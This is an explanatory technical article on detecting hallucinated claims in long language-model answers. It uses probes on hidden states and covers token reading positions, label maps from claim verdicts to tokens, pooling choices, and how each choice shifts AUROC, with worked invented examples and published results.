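# Where to read a language model's activations when checking claims in free-form text

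## Hidden states, probes and how claims in long answers are checked

Some of what a large language model writes sounds plausible but is false, which researchers call hallucination. In a long answer, such as a biography or a legal analysis, true and false statements are mixed, often within one sentence, so a single verdict on the whole answer helps a reader very little. Looking up every statement works but is slow and expensive. A faster, cheaper method uses the numbers the model computes while it processes the text, which carry some information about whether the text is true. A small classifier, called a probe, can learn to turn these numbers into a score for each claim.

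The model computes a separate hidden state for each token, and a claim spans many tokens. A detector's builder must therefore choose which tokens' hidden states the probe reads. The builder must also choose how to assign labels, because fact-checkers judge whole claims, while a probe that works token by token needs a label for each token. Published detectors make both choices in quite different ways, which is one reason their scores are hard to compare.

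### One sentence, fifteen tokens

Suppose a user asks a model for a biography of Elsa Marenholt, an invented botanist, and the answer begins:

> Elsa Marenholt is a Norwegian botanist. She was born in Bergen in 1964 and studied under Karl Lindqvist.

Suppose also that an encyclopedia gives her birthplace as Bergen, her birth year as 1962 and her teacher as Karl Lindqvist. The second sentence then contains one error, the year.

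A language model does not work on letters or words. A tokeniser, a fixed program that runs before the model, cuts the text into tokens, each of them a word, a part of a word or a punctuation mark. It might cut the second sentence like this:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | was | born | in | Bergen | in | 19 | 64 | and | studied | under | Karl | Lind | qvist | . |

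The tokeniser has split the year into two tokens, and only the second is wrong, since the correct year also starts with "19". *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, "born in 2002", where the error may be in "02" alone. Some tokenisers keep a whole year together, some allow at most three digits per token, and some give each digit its own token, so the error in the same wrong year can fall on a different token in a different model.

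### Hidden states and causal attention

The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which takes in the lists at all positions and computes new ones. The list at position i after layer ℓ is called a hidden state, or activation, and is written h(i, ℓ). Llama-3.1-8B, an open model used repeatedly in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so the fifteen tokens above produce 480 hidden states. A probe usually reads one layer. Obeso and colleagues use the layer 95% of the way up the stack, which is layer 30 in a 32-layer model.

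Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between positions. In models that write text from left to right the attention is causal, meaning that each position can draw on itself and on earlier positions only:

h(i, ℓ) = F(h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1))

The same restriction holds at every layer, so the state at position i depends only on tokens 1 to i. Token 1 is the first token of the user's prompt, so the states in the example also reflect the request and the first sentence. The state at "Lind" is the same whether the surname continues with "qvist" or "berg", so the output of a probe at "Karl" or "Lind" cannot depend on how the name ends. Likewise, a probe at "19" cannot distinguish 1962 from 1964.

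Early states may still be useful. The state at "19" could differ between a person whose birth year appeared often in the training data and one who barely appeared there, and a probe could detect that difference. Its score would then estimate the risk that the model gets the year wrong, and would be the same whichever year the model went on to write.

Later text never changes an earlier state, so a researcher can also run a finished answer back through the model and recover the states it had while writing, apart from rounding differences. The researcher can instead run the answer through a different model, called an observer model, and apply the probe to that model's hidden states.

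### The off-by-one fact

To write the next token, the model converts the top-layer state at the current position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and draws one. With L for the last layer and U for a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry (and leaving out a rescaling step), the calculation is:

P(token i+1 | tokens 1 to i) = softmax(U · h(i, L))

The softmax function turns a list of arbitrary numbers into positive ones that add up to 1.

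So the probabilities for token i come from the state at i−1, while a probe "at token i" reads a state that already includes token i. In the example, the probabilities for "64" come from the state at "19", position 7. A probe at "64" reads the state at position 8, which the model computes with "64" already in the input and uses to compute the probabilities for the next token, "and".

When comparing probes with older detectors that use the probabilities directly, it is easy to overlook that a probe reading the state at a token works one position later than the probabilities that token was chosen from. Obeso and colleagues test two of these older detectors, entropy and perplexity. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and perplexity measures how improbable the token it actually wrote was. If the model gave "62" and "64" similar probabilities,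 that uncertainty shows in the distribution computed at position 7. The state at position 8 may still carry traces of it, along with the fact that "64" was chosen.

### The linear probe

The simplest probe, and the commonest in this research, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds the products and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

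Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. For example, suppose a toy state has three numbers, h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), with w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −1. The sum is 0.5 − 0.6 + 1.6 − 1 = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62. A probe that predicts falsehood would give this token about a 62% chance of belonging to something false.

Training uses hidden states labeled y = 1 for false and y = 0 for true, and adjusts w and b to minimize the average cross-entropy loss, −y·log p − (1−y)·log(1−p), which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The language model does not change. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) add a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero. They also try XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and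 can capture relations a weighted sum would miss. Their probes output the probability that a claim is true, so a high score means the opposite of a high score in Obeso and colleagues' work.

A high probe score shows that states and labels are statistically linked, but the model may or may not use the same information when it writes.

### Two ways to score a probe

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false item receives a higher score than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. Suppose two false claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three true claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The false claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect probe reaches 1.0. Only the order of the scores matters, so a probe could give every claim a probability above 0.9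 and still reach 1.0. The items can be tokens, names, claims or whole answers, and an AUROC over tokens is a different quantity from an AUROC over claims, even when both come from the same probe and the same text.

Using a detector requires setting a threshold and flagging whatever scores above it. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate measures performance at one such threshold. At a rate of 10%, the threshold is set so that the detector wrongly flags one in ten true items, and recall is the share of false items it flags. Obeso and colleagues report this figure as R@0.1, alongside AUROC.

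Neither measure depends on how common falsehoods are, but the share of flags that are right does. If 300 of 1,000 claims are false, a detector with 60% recall at a 10% false-positive rate catches 180 false claims and wrongly flags 70 true ones, so 72% of its flags are right. If only 40 of the 1,000 are false, it catches 24 and wrongly flags 96, so 20% of its flags are right.

### Where the labels come from: FActScore

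Training a probe requires examples with known answers. For long text, these mostly come from pipelines that split an answer into atomic claims and check each one against a source. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) still describe splitting, retrieving and verifying as the existing approach, but argue that the splitting introduces errors.

The template for checking claims in long answers is *FActScore* (2023). Min, Krishna and colleagues prompted three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. An answer's score is the share of its atomic facts that the source supports, where an atomic fact is a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts, which is why it makes sense to check individual facts instead of whole sentences. Annotators marked each fact as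 supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. The irrelevant label includes facts that depend on an earlier unsupported one, and anyone who trains a probe on these data has to decide how to handle that label.

At about $4 an answer, human checking was too dear to repeat for every new model, so Min and colleagues automated it:

1. A program splits the answer into sentences.
2. A language model, InstructGPT in the original, breaks each sentence into atomic facts, with worked examples in its prompt.
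3. A search program fetches the five most relevant passages from the person's own Wikipedia page. As Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, describe, it searches with the person's name and the fact together.
4. A second language model receives the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?".

FActScore does not rewrite its facts to stand alone. One of the worked examples in its prompt includes the fact "He is a producer", with the pronoun unresolved. This does little harm as long as the search is limited to one person's page, because the pipeline specifies the person separately.

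Min and colleagues report that their best estimators come within 2 percentage points of the human score. That score is an average over many facts, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, whereas a probe learns from individual labels. To measure those, they give an F1 score for finding unsupported facts, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors caught. With ChatGPT as the checker and retrieved passages, F1 was 87.5 out of 100 on InstructGPT's biographies, 80.2 on ChatGPT's and 65.8 on those of PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web. Lage and Ostermann's version, which replaces the closed models with open ones, also shows that overall results can agree while labels differ. It ranked ten language models in the same order as the original, with a correlation above 0.99, but ChatGPT's score fell from 71.6 to 46.5 on the same biographies. A probe trained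 on one version's labels would therefore learn a rather different line between true and false from a probe trained on the other's.

A claim labeled "not supported" may still be true. Min and colleagues searched the web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, and found support for three of them.

Their data could also make a probe look better than it is. The share of ChatGPT's facts that Wikipedia supports drops from 80% to 16% as the people described become rarer, and for all three systems, facts late in an answer are supported less often than early ones. A probe could therefore beat guessing by recognising only an obscure topic or a late position in the text.

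### Web search and facts that stand alone: SAFE

Jerry Wei and colleagues moved the method from Wikipedia to the open web in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced a prompt set, LongFact, and a checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). LongFact has 2,280 prompts in two groups. *HalluLens* (2025) describes one group as asking about concepts within a topic and the other as asking about particular objects. According to *PASS-FC* (2025), SAFE splits an answer into self-contained facts, drops those irrelevant to the prompt and checks the rest through repeated Google searches, using a language model to write the queries and assess the results.

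A search of the whole web is not tied to a page about one topic, so "She was born in 1964" is useless as a query. SAFE therefore has a model revise each fact until it makes sense by itself. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, applied SAFE's revision prompt to 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. The prompt changed 72.6% of the claims and raised their average length from 7.6 to 9.9 words. Revision raised the accuracy of checking from 68.7% to 73.4%, but 19 of the 25 revised claims they judged by hand were still ambiguous, because a full name does not identify a person when two people share it.

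SAFE's labels contain some errors. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a true statement about the actor Antonio Gasalla's many plays that SAFE marked as unsupported. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support the statement, but the short snippets in the search results did not. The paper promotes a rival checker, so its example illustrates a kind of error but doesn't show how common it is.

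### How rewriting cuts the link to the tokens

For the second sentence about Elsa Marenholt, a FActScore-style split might give "She was born in Bergen", "She was born in 1964" and "She studied under Karl Lindqvist". After the split alone, some facts no longer match a continuous span of the text. The second fact corresponds to tokens 1–3 and 6–8, skipping Bergen, and the third to token 1 and tokens 10–14. "She" belongs to all three facts, two of them true and one false, so it has no single label.

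Rewriting goes further. A SAFE-style revision of the second fact is "Elsa Marenholt was born in 1964.", in tokens perhaps:

| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa | Mar | en | holt | was | born | in | 19 | 64 | . |

The checker's verdict applies to a rewritten claim, a string of tokens that the model never wrote. In the claim, the name takes up four tokens where the original sentence has the single token "She", and a full stop follows the year where the original continues with "and". The token "64" occurs in both versions, but its hidden state differs because different text precedes it.

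The verdict can even depend on words from another part of the answer. Gunjal and Durrett cite the claim "The album was released in 2018", which a rewrite turned into a statement about a named compilation album. If the album were not a compilation, the date would be marked false because of that error. The same could happen here if a rewrite produced "Elsa Marenholt, a Norwegian botanist, was born in 1962" and she were Swedish. The claim would fail, and the correct year would be labeled false. Gunjal and Durrett find that SAFE's revision causes this kind of error in about 1.7% of claims, which is a small share, but one biography can contain dozens of claims.

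Tracing claims back to the text takes work. Wang and colleagues started from 6,953 claims that human annotators had extracted from model answers without recording the source sentences. They used text similarity to propose candidate sentences, had GPT-5.1 decide whether each sentence entailed the claim, and discarded unreliable matches. This left 5,020 matched sentences, though the difference between the two totals is not the number of failed matches, because several claims can share a sentence. Two annotators who checked 500 of the claim-sentence pairs agreed with GPT-5.1 on 97.4% and 95.2% of them. The matching is accurate, but it only identifies the sentence, and a probe on tokens needs a more precise location.

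Han and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the rewritten claim to a model as fresh input and probing the hidden states there. In their example, "He is a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences" becomes a sentence with Alexander Vovin as its subject. However, these are no longer the states the model had while it wrote the answer. Obeso and colleagues use those original states and label names, dates and similar items where they appear in the text, without rewriting the claims.

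### The places where a probe could read

The table below lists the candidate places to read activations for the false claim about the birth year. Position numbers refer to the original sentence, except in the row on the rewritten claim.

| Reading position | Tokens in the example | What the hidden state has taken in |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the year | "in" (6) | No part of the year |
| First token of the year | "19" (7) | The half that 1962 and 1964 share |
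| Last token of the year | "64" (8) | The complete year |
| Every token of the year, keeping the highest score | 7 and 8 | At 8, the complete year |
| Tokens after the error | "and" (9) onwards | The year and part of what follows |
| All tokens of the claim, averaged | 1–3 and 6–8 | A mixture of states from before and after the error |
| End of the sentence | "." (15) | All three claims |
| Rewritten claim, read separately | "Elsa" (1), "64" (9) or "." (10) | The rewritten claim up to that token, without the answer around it |
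| Whole answer, averaged | Every token of both sentences | Everything, with the year a small part of it |

If the user had asked only when Marenholt was born, "19" and "64" would be the exact answer tokens, the part of the response that answers the question. A biography doesn't answer one specific question, so someone first has to decide which tokens make up the detail being checked.

The full stop at position 15 comes after the whole sentence, but it has only one hidden state, so a given probe produces a single score for two true claims and a false one. It also comes seven tokens after the wrong year. This delay doesn't matter for a detector that reviews finished answers, but one meant to interrupt the model as it writes would act only after the wrong year had reached the reader.

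## From one label per claim to labels on tokens

A detector depends on four choices that papers often present as a single method: where the probe reads, which tokens get a label during training, how to combine the scores of several tokens, and which unit of text to score in the test. Two detectors that differ in only one of these choices can still have quite different AUROCs.

### Four choices behind one score

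In a "last-token probe", the builder puts the claim's label on its last token and reads the state there, so there are no token scores to combine and the test gives one score per claim. The name covers all of these choices, but most other designs need them spelled out. Obeso and colleagues, for example, label every token of an answer in training, read every token, keep the highest score within each name or date, and calculate AUROC over those names and dates.

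The unit used in training can also differ from the unit that annotators marked. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, in which people marked the unsupported spans. It trains a probe on 15,090 of these answers, each with a single label that is false if any span in the answer is unsupported. One of its scores for an answer is a weighted average of the probe's output (weight 0.55) and the highest score that a separate token-level detector gives anywhere in the answer (weight 0.45).

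A rule for combining scores is sometimes presented as a reading position. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) lists five ways to select tokens: all of them pooled, the first, the last, each one separately, and sliding windows of several tokens. The separate-token and sliding-window methods flag the whole answer if any token or window is flagged, which gives the same verdict as comparing the answer's highest score with the threshold.

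### Matching a verdict to tokens

Even when nobody rewrites the claims, a verdict can be hard to match to tokens, because a language model that marks errors may paraphrase or expand the passage it flags. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a step that restores the original wording of such passages before turning them into token labels. Obeso and colleagues ask their annotating model to copy each span exactly, and they discard any span they can't find in the answer.

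Even an exact span may not line up with the units a detector uses. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) labels words, and counts a word as false if more than half of its characters fall inside a marked span. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) converts token judgments into word judgments at test time, and flags a word only if the detector flags every token in it. In the invented biography of Elsa Marenholt, this rule would miss the wrong year if the detector correctly flagged "64" but not "19", whereas a rule that keeps the highest token score would catch it.

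### The label maps

A label map is a rule that turns a verdict on a span into labels on tokens. The table applies four label maps to the sentence about Marenholt, where the spans "Bergen" and "Karl Lindqvist" are true and "1964" is false. A dash means the token is excluded from the training loss, and question marks on two tokens mean at least one of them is false.

| Label map | She | was | born | in | Bergen | in | 19 | 64 | and | studied | under | Karl | Lind | qvist | . |
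|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen position (last token of the span) | – | – | – | – | 0 | – | – | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | 0 | – |
| Copied label, other tokens labeled 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copied label, other tokens masked | – | – | – | – | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| At least one token false | – | – | – | – | 0 | – | ? | ? | – | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

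When the builder labels one token in each span, choosing the last one puts the label on a state computed from the whole span. But a probe trained at a single position learns nothing about the others, so running it on them at test time means applying it to states unlike those it trained on.

Copied labels give the probe many more examples, but some are wrong for their tokens. According to *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion*, the false spans in RAGTruth have a median length of 5 tokens and a mean of 9.4, and only 10.5% consist of a single token. If only the date in a nine-token span is wrong, the other tokens still get the label 1. Some of them come before the date, so their states can't reflect the error.

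Copying also produces long runs of identical labels. In RAGTruth, a token is labelled false 90.2% of the time when the token before it is labelled false, compared with 0.6% when the token before it is labelled true. *CORTEX* (2026) trains on such labels and afterwards smooths its scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar ones. Such smoothing can bring the scores closer to the annotation without locating the error more accurately.

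#### Tokens outside every span

Most tokens in an answer are background tokens, which belong to no annotated span. Obeso and colleagues label them 0 and give tokens inside spans ten times as much weight, so that the easy background tokens don't dominate training. The lower background weight also helps when annotators miss an error, because its tokens are labeled 0 too and the penalty for flagging them is small. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines its task only over annotated tokens.

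A probe that has learned low scores for background tokens such as "was" and "and" can highlight errors in running text, where nobody has marked the names in advance. If the background was masked in training, the probe's scores there could be anything. But including background labels in the evaluation can inflate a probe's AUROC. In an invented example, an answer has 10 tokens in false names, 10 in true names and 80 outside any name, and a probe gives 1 to every name token and 0 to everything else. This probe can't tell true names from false ones, but each false token scores higher than 80 of the 90 tokens labeled 0 and ties with the other 10. Its AUROC is therefore 85/90, or 0.94, over all tokens and 0.50 over names alone.

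#### At least one token false

The last row of the table comes from multiple-instance learning, a method for data in which each label applies to a group of items, called a bag. If a bag is labeled true, every token in it counts as true. If it is labeled false, at least one token is false, and the false tokens have to be identified during training.

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, apply this to whole answers. Their detector, HaMI, gives every token a score and averages the k highest, where k is a tenth of the answer's length, rounded down, plus one. An answer of 10 tokens has k = 2, and one of 35 tokens has k = 4. With S⁺ for this average in a false answer and S⁻ in a true one, the main part of the loss is:

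loss = 1 − S⁺ + S⁻

If the false answer averages 0.7 and the true one 0.2, the loss is 0.5. Training lowers the loss by raising the scores of the top tokens in the false answer and lowering those in the true one. This term doesn't directly affect the other tokens. A second term penalizes the squared difference between the scores of neighbouring tokens.

Niu and colleagues compared HaMI, which chooses tokens adaptively, with probes at fixed positions on two sets of questions and two models, with answers averaging 10 to 17.5 tokens. HaMI's AUROC was 0.038 to 0.059 higher than that of the first-token probe, but only 0.007 to 0.030 higher than that of the last-token probe. HaMI also scales the hidden states by how often several sampled answers to the same question agree. On trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B, removing this scaling lowered its AUROC from 0.897 to 0.854, a much larger difference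 than the 0.007 between HaMI and the last-token probe. In answers this short, choosing tokens adaptively seems to improve detection only a little over reading the last token.

The same idea works inside a single span, and Obeso and colleagues add a training loss on the highest-scoring token of each one.

### A small test of copied labels

An informal experiment by a single researcher shows that copying a claim's label to its tokens can go badly wrong. The researcher had Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate about 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and asked for one true and one false fact in the answer. One wrong answer correctly places the capital of France on the Seine but then names it as London.

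A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, received about 150 of the wrong answers and marked the tokens that made them false. It skipped tokens in around 10% of cases and marked nothing in around 30%. The researcher dropped these answers, which left about 100 with labels on individual tokens. The marked tokens got a label of 1, and all other tokens, including every token in the right answers, got 0.

The researcher then trained logistic regression probes on states from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, in four ways:

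- on the average of the states in a sequence
- on the state at the last token
- on every token, with the label of the whole sequence copied to each
- on every token, with Haiku's individual labels

The average and the last token did about equally well at telling true from false, but copying the claim's label to every token did badly. The researcher explains that early tokens carry no information about whether the answer will be false. The paired answers make the problem worse. Both the right and the wrong answer begin with "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is", so a left-to-right model computes identical states for those words in both. Copying labels those states 0 in one answer and 1 in the other, so no probe can match both labels.

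The probe trained with labels on individual tokens usually gave high scores to incorrect words and low scores to the rest, but it missed some incorrect words and did poorly on names that span several tokens, which Haiku had labeled inconsistently. Its scores also separated true statements from false ones better than those of the probe on averaged states, even though it was trained on only 114 statements and the other probe on more than 600.

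The researcher warns against reading much into that comparison, because the two probes had different training and test sets and the new probe's result may have been luck. The questions were also narrow, and the researcher used the test set to help choose the strength of the penalty on the weights and lightly cherry-picked the displayed examples. A quick test on statements in another format gave mostly negative results. Claude had written all the text, so the experiment can't show how the probe would do on Qwen's own mistakes. The experiment also left out the most relevant alternative, a probe trained on its highest score in a sequence, which needs no labels on individual tokens.

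### One set of scores, five results

The choices that remain after training can still change a result from worse than guessing to perfect. Suppose a probe gives these invented scores to the tokens of two true and two false entities.

| Entity | Label | Token scores | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | .30, .14 | .22 | .30 |
| B | true | .40, .05, .10 | .18 | .40 |
| C | false | .05, .05, .05, .05, .80 | .20 | .80 |
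| D | false | .60, .50, .05 | .38 | .60 |

Two false and two true entities make four pairs to compare.

| What the test scores | False | True | Pairs won | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | .05, .60 | .30, .40 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Last token | .80, .05 | .14, .10 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| Mean of the token scores | .20, .38 | .22, .18 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| Span maximum | .80, .60 | .30, .40 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
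| Single tokens with copied labels | 8 tokens | 5 tokens | 17.5 of 40 | 0.44 |

Entity C scores high only at the end and entity D only near the start, so each fixed position catches one and misses the other. The mean ranks C just below A because C's four low scores dilute its high one.

In the last row the units are tokens, and 8 false tokens against 5 true ones make 40 pairs. The false tokens at .80, .60 and .50 score higher than all five true tokens, which gives 15 points. Each of the five false tokens at .05 scores lower than four true tokens and ties with the fifth. A tie counts as half a point, so these add 2.5, for a total of 17.5 out of 40. The probe separates the entities perfectly by their maximum but looks worse than guessing over tokens, only because the low-scoring tokens of C and D were labeled false when the entity labels were copied to them.

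### Averaging scores or averaging states

"Mean pooling" can refer to averaging the token scores, as above, or to averaging the hidden states and scoring the result once. For a linear probe, scoring the average state is equivalent to averaging the sums w·h + b and then applying σ. A score of .05 corresponds to a sum of about −2.9, and .80 to +1.4, so low-scoring tokens lower the result more than they do in an average of the scores. The true entities in the example then get .21 and .14, and the false ones .11 and .30. C, the false entity at .11, now scores below both true entities, and the AUROC drops from 0.75 to 0.50.

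The order matters for a maximum too. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) trains a detector that converts each token's hidden state into 256 learned features, keeps the highest value of each feature across the answer, and calculates one score from those values. The values can come from different tokens, so this isn't the same as keeping the highest token score. On short answers, with average lengths of 6 to 35 tokens, the detector beat a version that averages the features in all twelve combinations of three models and four question sets. The average gain for each model was 0.015 to 0.021 AUROC.

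When Fujikawa and Sato pooled the raw hidden states before extracting features, the maximum did worse than the mean in nine of the twelve combinations. With Llama-3.3-70B on trivia questions, extracting features first instead raised the maximum's score from 0.880 to 0.937, while the mean's barely changed, from 0.913 to 0.911. A claim that the maximum beats the mean therefore needs to specify what the detector takes the maximum of.

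Fujikawa and Sato argue that the maximum works better than the mean because errors are sparse. If one token in thirty carries the signal, averaging shrinks the signal to a thirtieth and weakens its effect on training too. This should matter more in longer text. With Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, the maximum's lead over the mean grew from 0.081 at a limit of 256 tokens to 0.121 at 1,024. But they point out that the prompts and the share of false answers changed along with the length. At the longer limit, only 69 of this model's training answers were false.

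### Longer spans have higher maximums

The maximum also has a weakness, which appears with long spans. If a fifth entity, E, is true and has 13 tokens, one at .70 and twelve at .05, its mean is .10 but its maximum is .70.

There are now six pairs. By the mean, D scores higher than all three true entities, and C scores higher than B and E but below A, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. By the maximum, C scores higher than all three, but D, at .60, scores below E, so the AUROC is again 0.83. One stray token in a long true span has removed the maximum's advantage. The AUROC over single tokens rises from 0.44 to 0.59 because E adds twelve true tokens with low scores.

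Long spans produce such accidents more often. If each token of a true span crosses the threshold with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that an n-token span gets flagged is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

At q = 5%, the detector wrongly flags 23% of true 5-token spans and 49% of true 13-token spans. These lengths are the median and 90th percentile of the spans that Obeso and colleagues extracted.

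Taking the maximum token score inflates AUROC when false spans are longer and lowers it when true spans are longer. Suppose a useless probe draws every token's score at random from the same distribution, and it scores a false span of 13 tokens and a true one of 5. The highest of the 18 scores is equally likely to fall on any token, so the false span gets the higher maximum with probability 13/18. The AUROC is therefore 0.72 instead of the 0.5 expected from chance. If the lengths are swapped, it is 0.28. Obeso and colleagues note that their longest spans often come from false relations between real things, which would tend to inflate AUROC.

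Longer false spans can lower the other measures. If a false span has one token at .80 and the rest at .05, its mean is .20 with 5 tokens but .11 with 13. Results with copied labels also get worse, because 12 of the 13 tokens are labeled false but score like true ones.

Span length affects the maximum score most when token scores are independent. Neighbouring states share most of their context, so their scores tend to rise and fall together, and if all the tokens in a span had the same score, its length would make no difference. HaMI's rule of averaging the top tenth of token scores also limits the effect in long answers, because the number of tokens it averages grows with the text. Below ten tokens, though, the rule takes only the highest score, so it would not reduce the effect for most names and dates.

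Scoring each span by its number of tokens shows whether length alone separates true spans from false ones. If the AUROC is well away from 0.5, comparing true and false spans of the same length is a fairer test of a probe.

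## Reading at the exact answer and at the end of a sentence

A detector that reads a single hidden state needs no rule for combining scores, but its builder still has to choose which token to read. Many earlier probes read the last token of the answer, and some read the last token of the prompt. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared these positions with the tokens that state the answer, and found that the choice of token can change AUROC by more than 0.1.

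The experiments used four open models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on ten datasets that included trivia, arithmetic and film reviews. The models answered in free-form text. Asked for the capital of Connecticut, a model might write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", where "Hartford" is the exact answer. Each response had one label, right or wrong, and a logistic regression probe predicted that label from one hidden state.

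### Finding the answer inside a response

Orgad and colleagues define exact answer tokens as those whose modification would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring whatever the model writes afterwards. Testing every token this way would be laborious, so they locate the answer with a simpler procedure:

1. If a task allows only a few answers, simple text rules find the one the model gave.
2. For open questions, a program searches the response for the known correct answer.
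3. If the correct answer isn't there, Mistral-7B-Instruct reads the question and the response and copies out the short answer. It gets up to five attempts, and the copied text must occur in the response.

They drop questions for which this produces no valid answer. In a check on 1,000 trivia questions, each of the four models successfully extracted the answer from its own responses 95% to 99% of the time.

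Steps 2 and 3 find right and wrong answers by different methods, which could help a probe tell them apart. For example, the reference answer might be just "Hartford", while the extracting model copies "Boston, Massachusetts" from a wrong response. The last answer token would then be a city in one case and a state in the other, and a probe could learn that difference.

A later experiment suggests that any such advantage is small. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o extract the answer from every response, right or wrong, and a manual check found that 96.6% of the extractions were correct. Their probe on Llama-3-8B reached an AUROC of 0.78 on trivia, compared with 0.82 for Orgad and colleagues. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, it reached 0.82, compared with 0.81. Luo and colleagues had a fifth as many training examples, which may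 account for their lower trivia score.

### Where the signal is strongest

The table gives the AUROC that Orgad and colleagues report for the two instruction-tuned models on three tasks. In the pronoun task, the model has to identify which of two people a pronoun refers to. The result for each position comes from the layer that did best on validation data.

| Reading position | Mistral: trivia | Mistral: pronouns | Mistral: arithmetic | Llama: trivia | Llama: pronouns | Llama: arithmetic |
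|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Token after the answer | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Second-last token of the response | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Probing every token in turn gave the same pattern in nearly all datasets and models. AUROC was high right after the prompt, fell while the model wrote the opening words, peaked at the exact answer, and rose again, less steeply, near the end of the response. Probes also did better at the last token of the answer than at its first token or the token just before the answer. This fits causal attention, since the states at those earlier positions don't contain the whole answer.

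The gain varies a lot. Across the forty combinations of model and dataset, reading at the last answer token works better than reading at the last token of the response in 38, with a median gain of 0.08. The largest gain, 0.32, is on pronouns with the base Llama. Gains are smaller on factual recall, which is closest to what writing a biography requires. On the three datasets that Orgad and colleagues put in this group (trivia, HotpotQA without supporting documents, and questions about film roles), the average gain is 0.05, or about 0.03 without Mistral-7B-Instruct. The two combinations where the last answer token does worse are both on film roles, with the base models.

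Other positions occasionally give better results too. When the base Mistral model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a probe at the end of the question scored 0.88, compared with 0.84 at the answer.

Choosing the right tokens also helps detectors that don't use hidden states. One older method takes the lowest logit in a response, where a logit is a token's raw score before softmax converts it to a probability. On trivia questions with Mistral-7B-Instruct, restricting this method to the answer tokens raised its AUROC from 0.63 to 0.75. So part of the benefit comes from ignoring words that have no bearing on the answer.

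### Hard questions and wrong answers

A probe at the end of the question scores 0.76 on trivia with Mistral-7B-Instruct, even though the hidden state at that point contains no part of the answer. The probe can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right. A probe at the answer may rely on the same information, in which case it would partly detect hard questions instead of wrong answers.

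To separate an answer's correctness from the question's difficulty, a test has to compare different answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses to each question and selected the one that the probe at the last answer token scored as most likely to be correct. One question asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000. Mistral-7B-Instruct answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon", the correct answer, once. The probe gave Blaenavon the highest score. The question's difficulty can't explain this, because it is the same for all 30 responses.

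When this model gave the same wrong answer to a trivia question in at least half of its responses but the correct answer at least once, the probe chose the correct answer 53% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice. Over all trivia questions, the probe was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the most frequent answer. For the base Mistral, the probe was right on 62% of trivia questions, below the 65% for the most frequent answer. The state at the answer therefore carries some information about the particular answer, but how much depends on the model.

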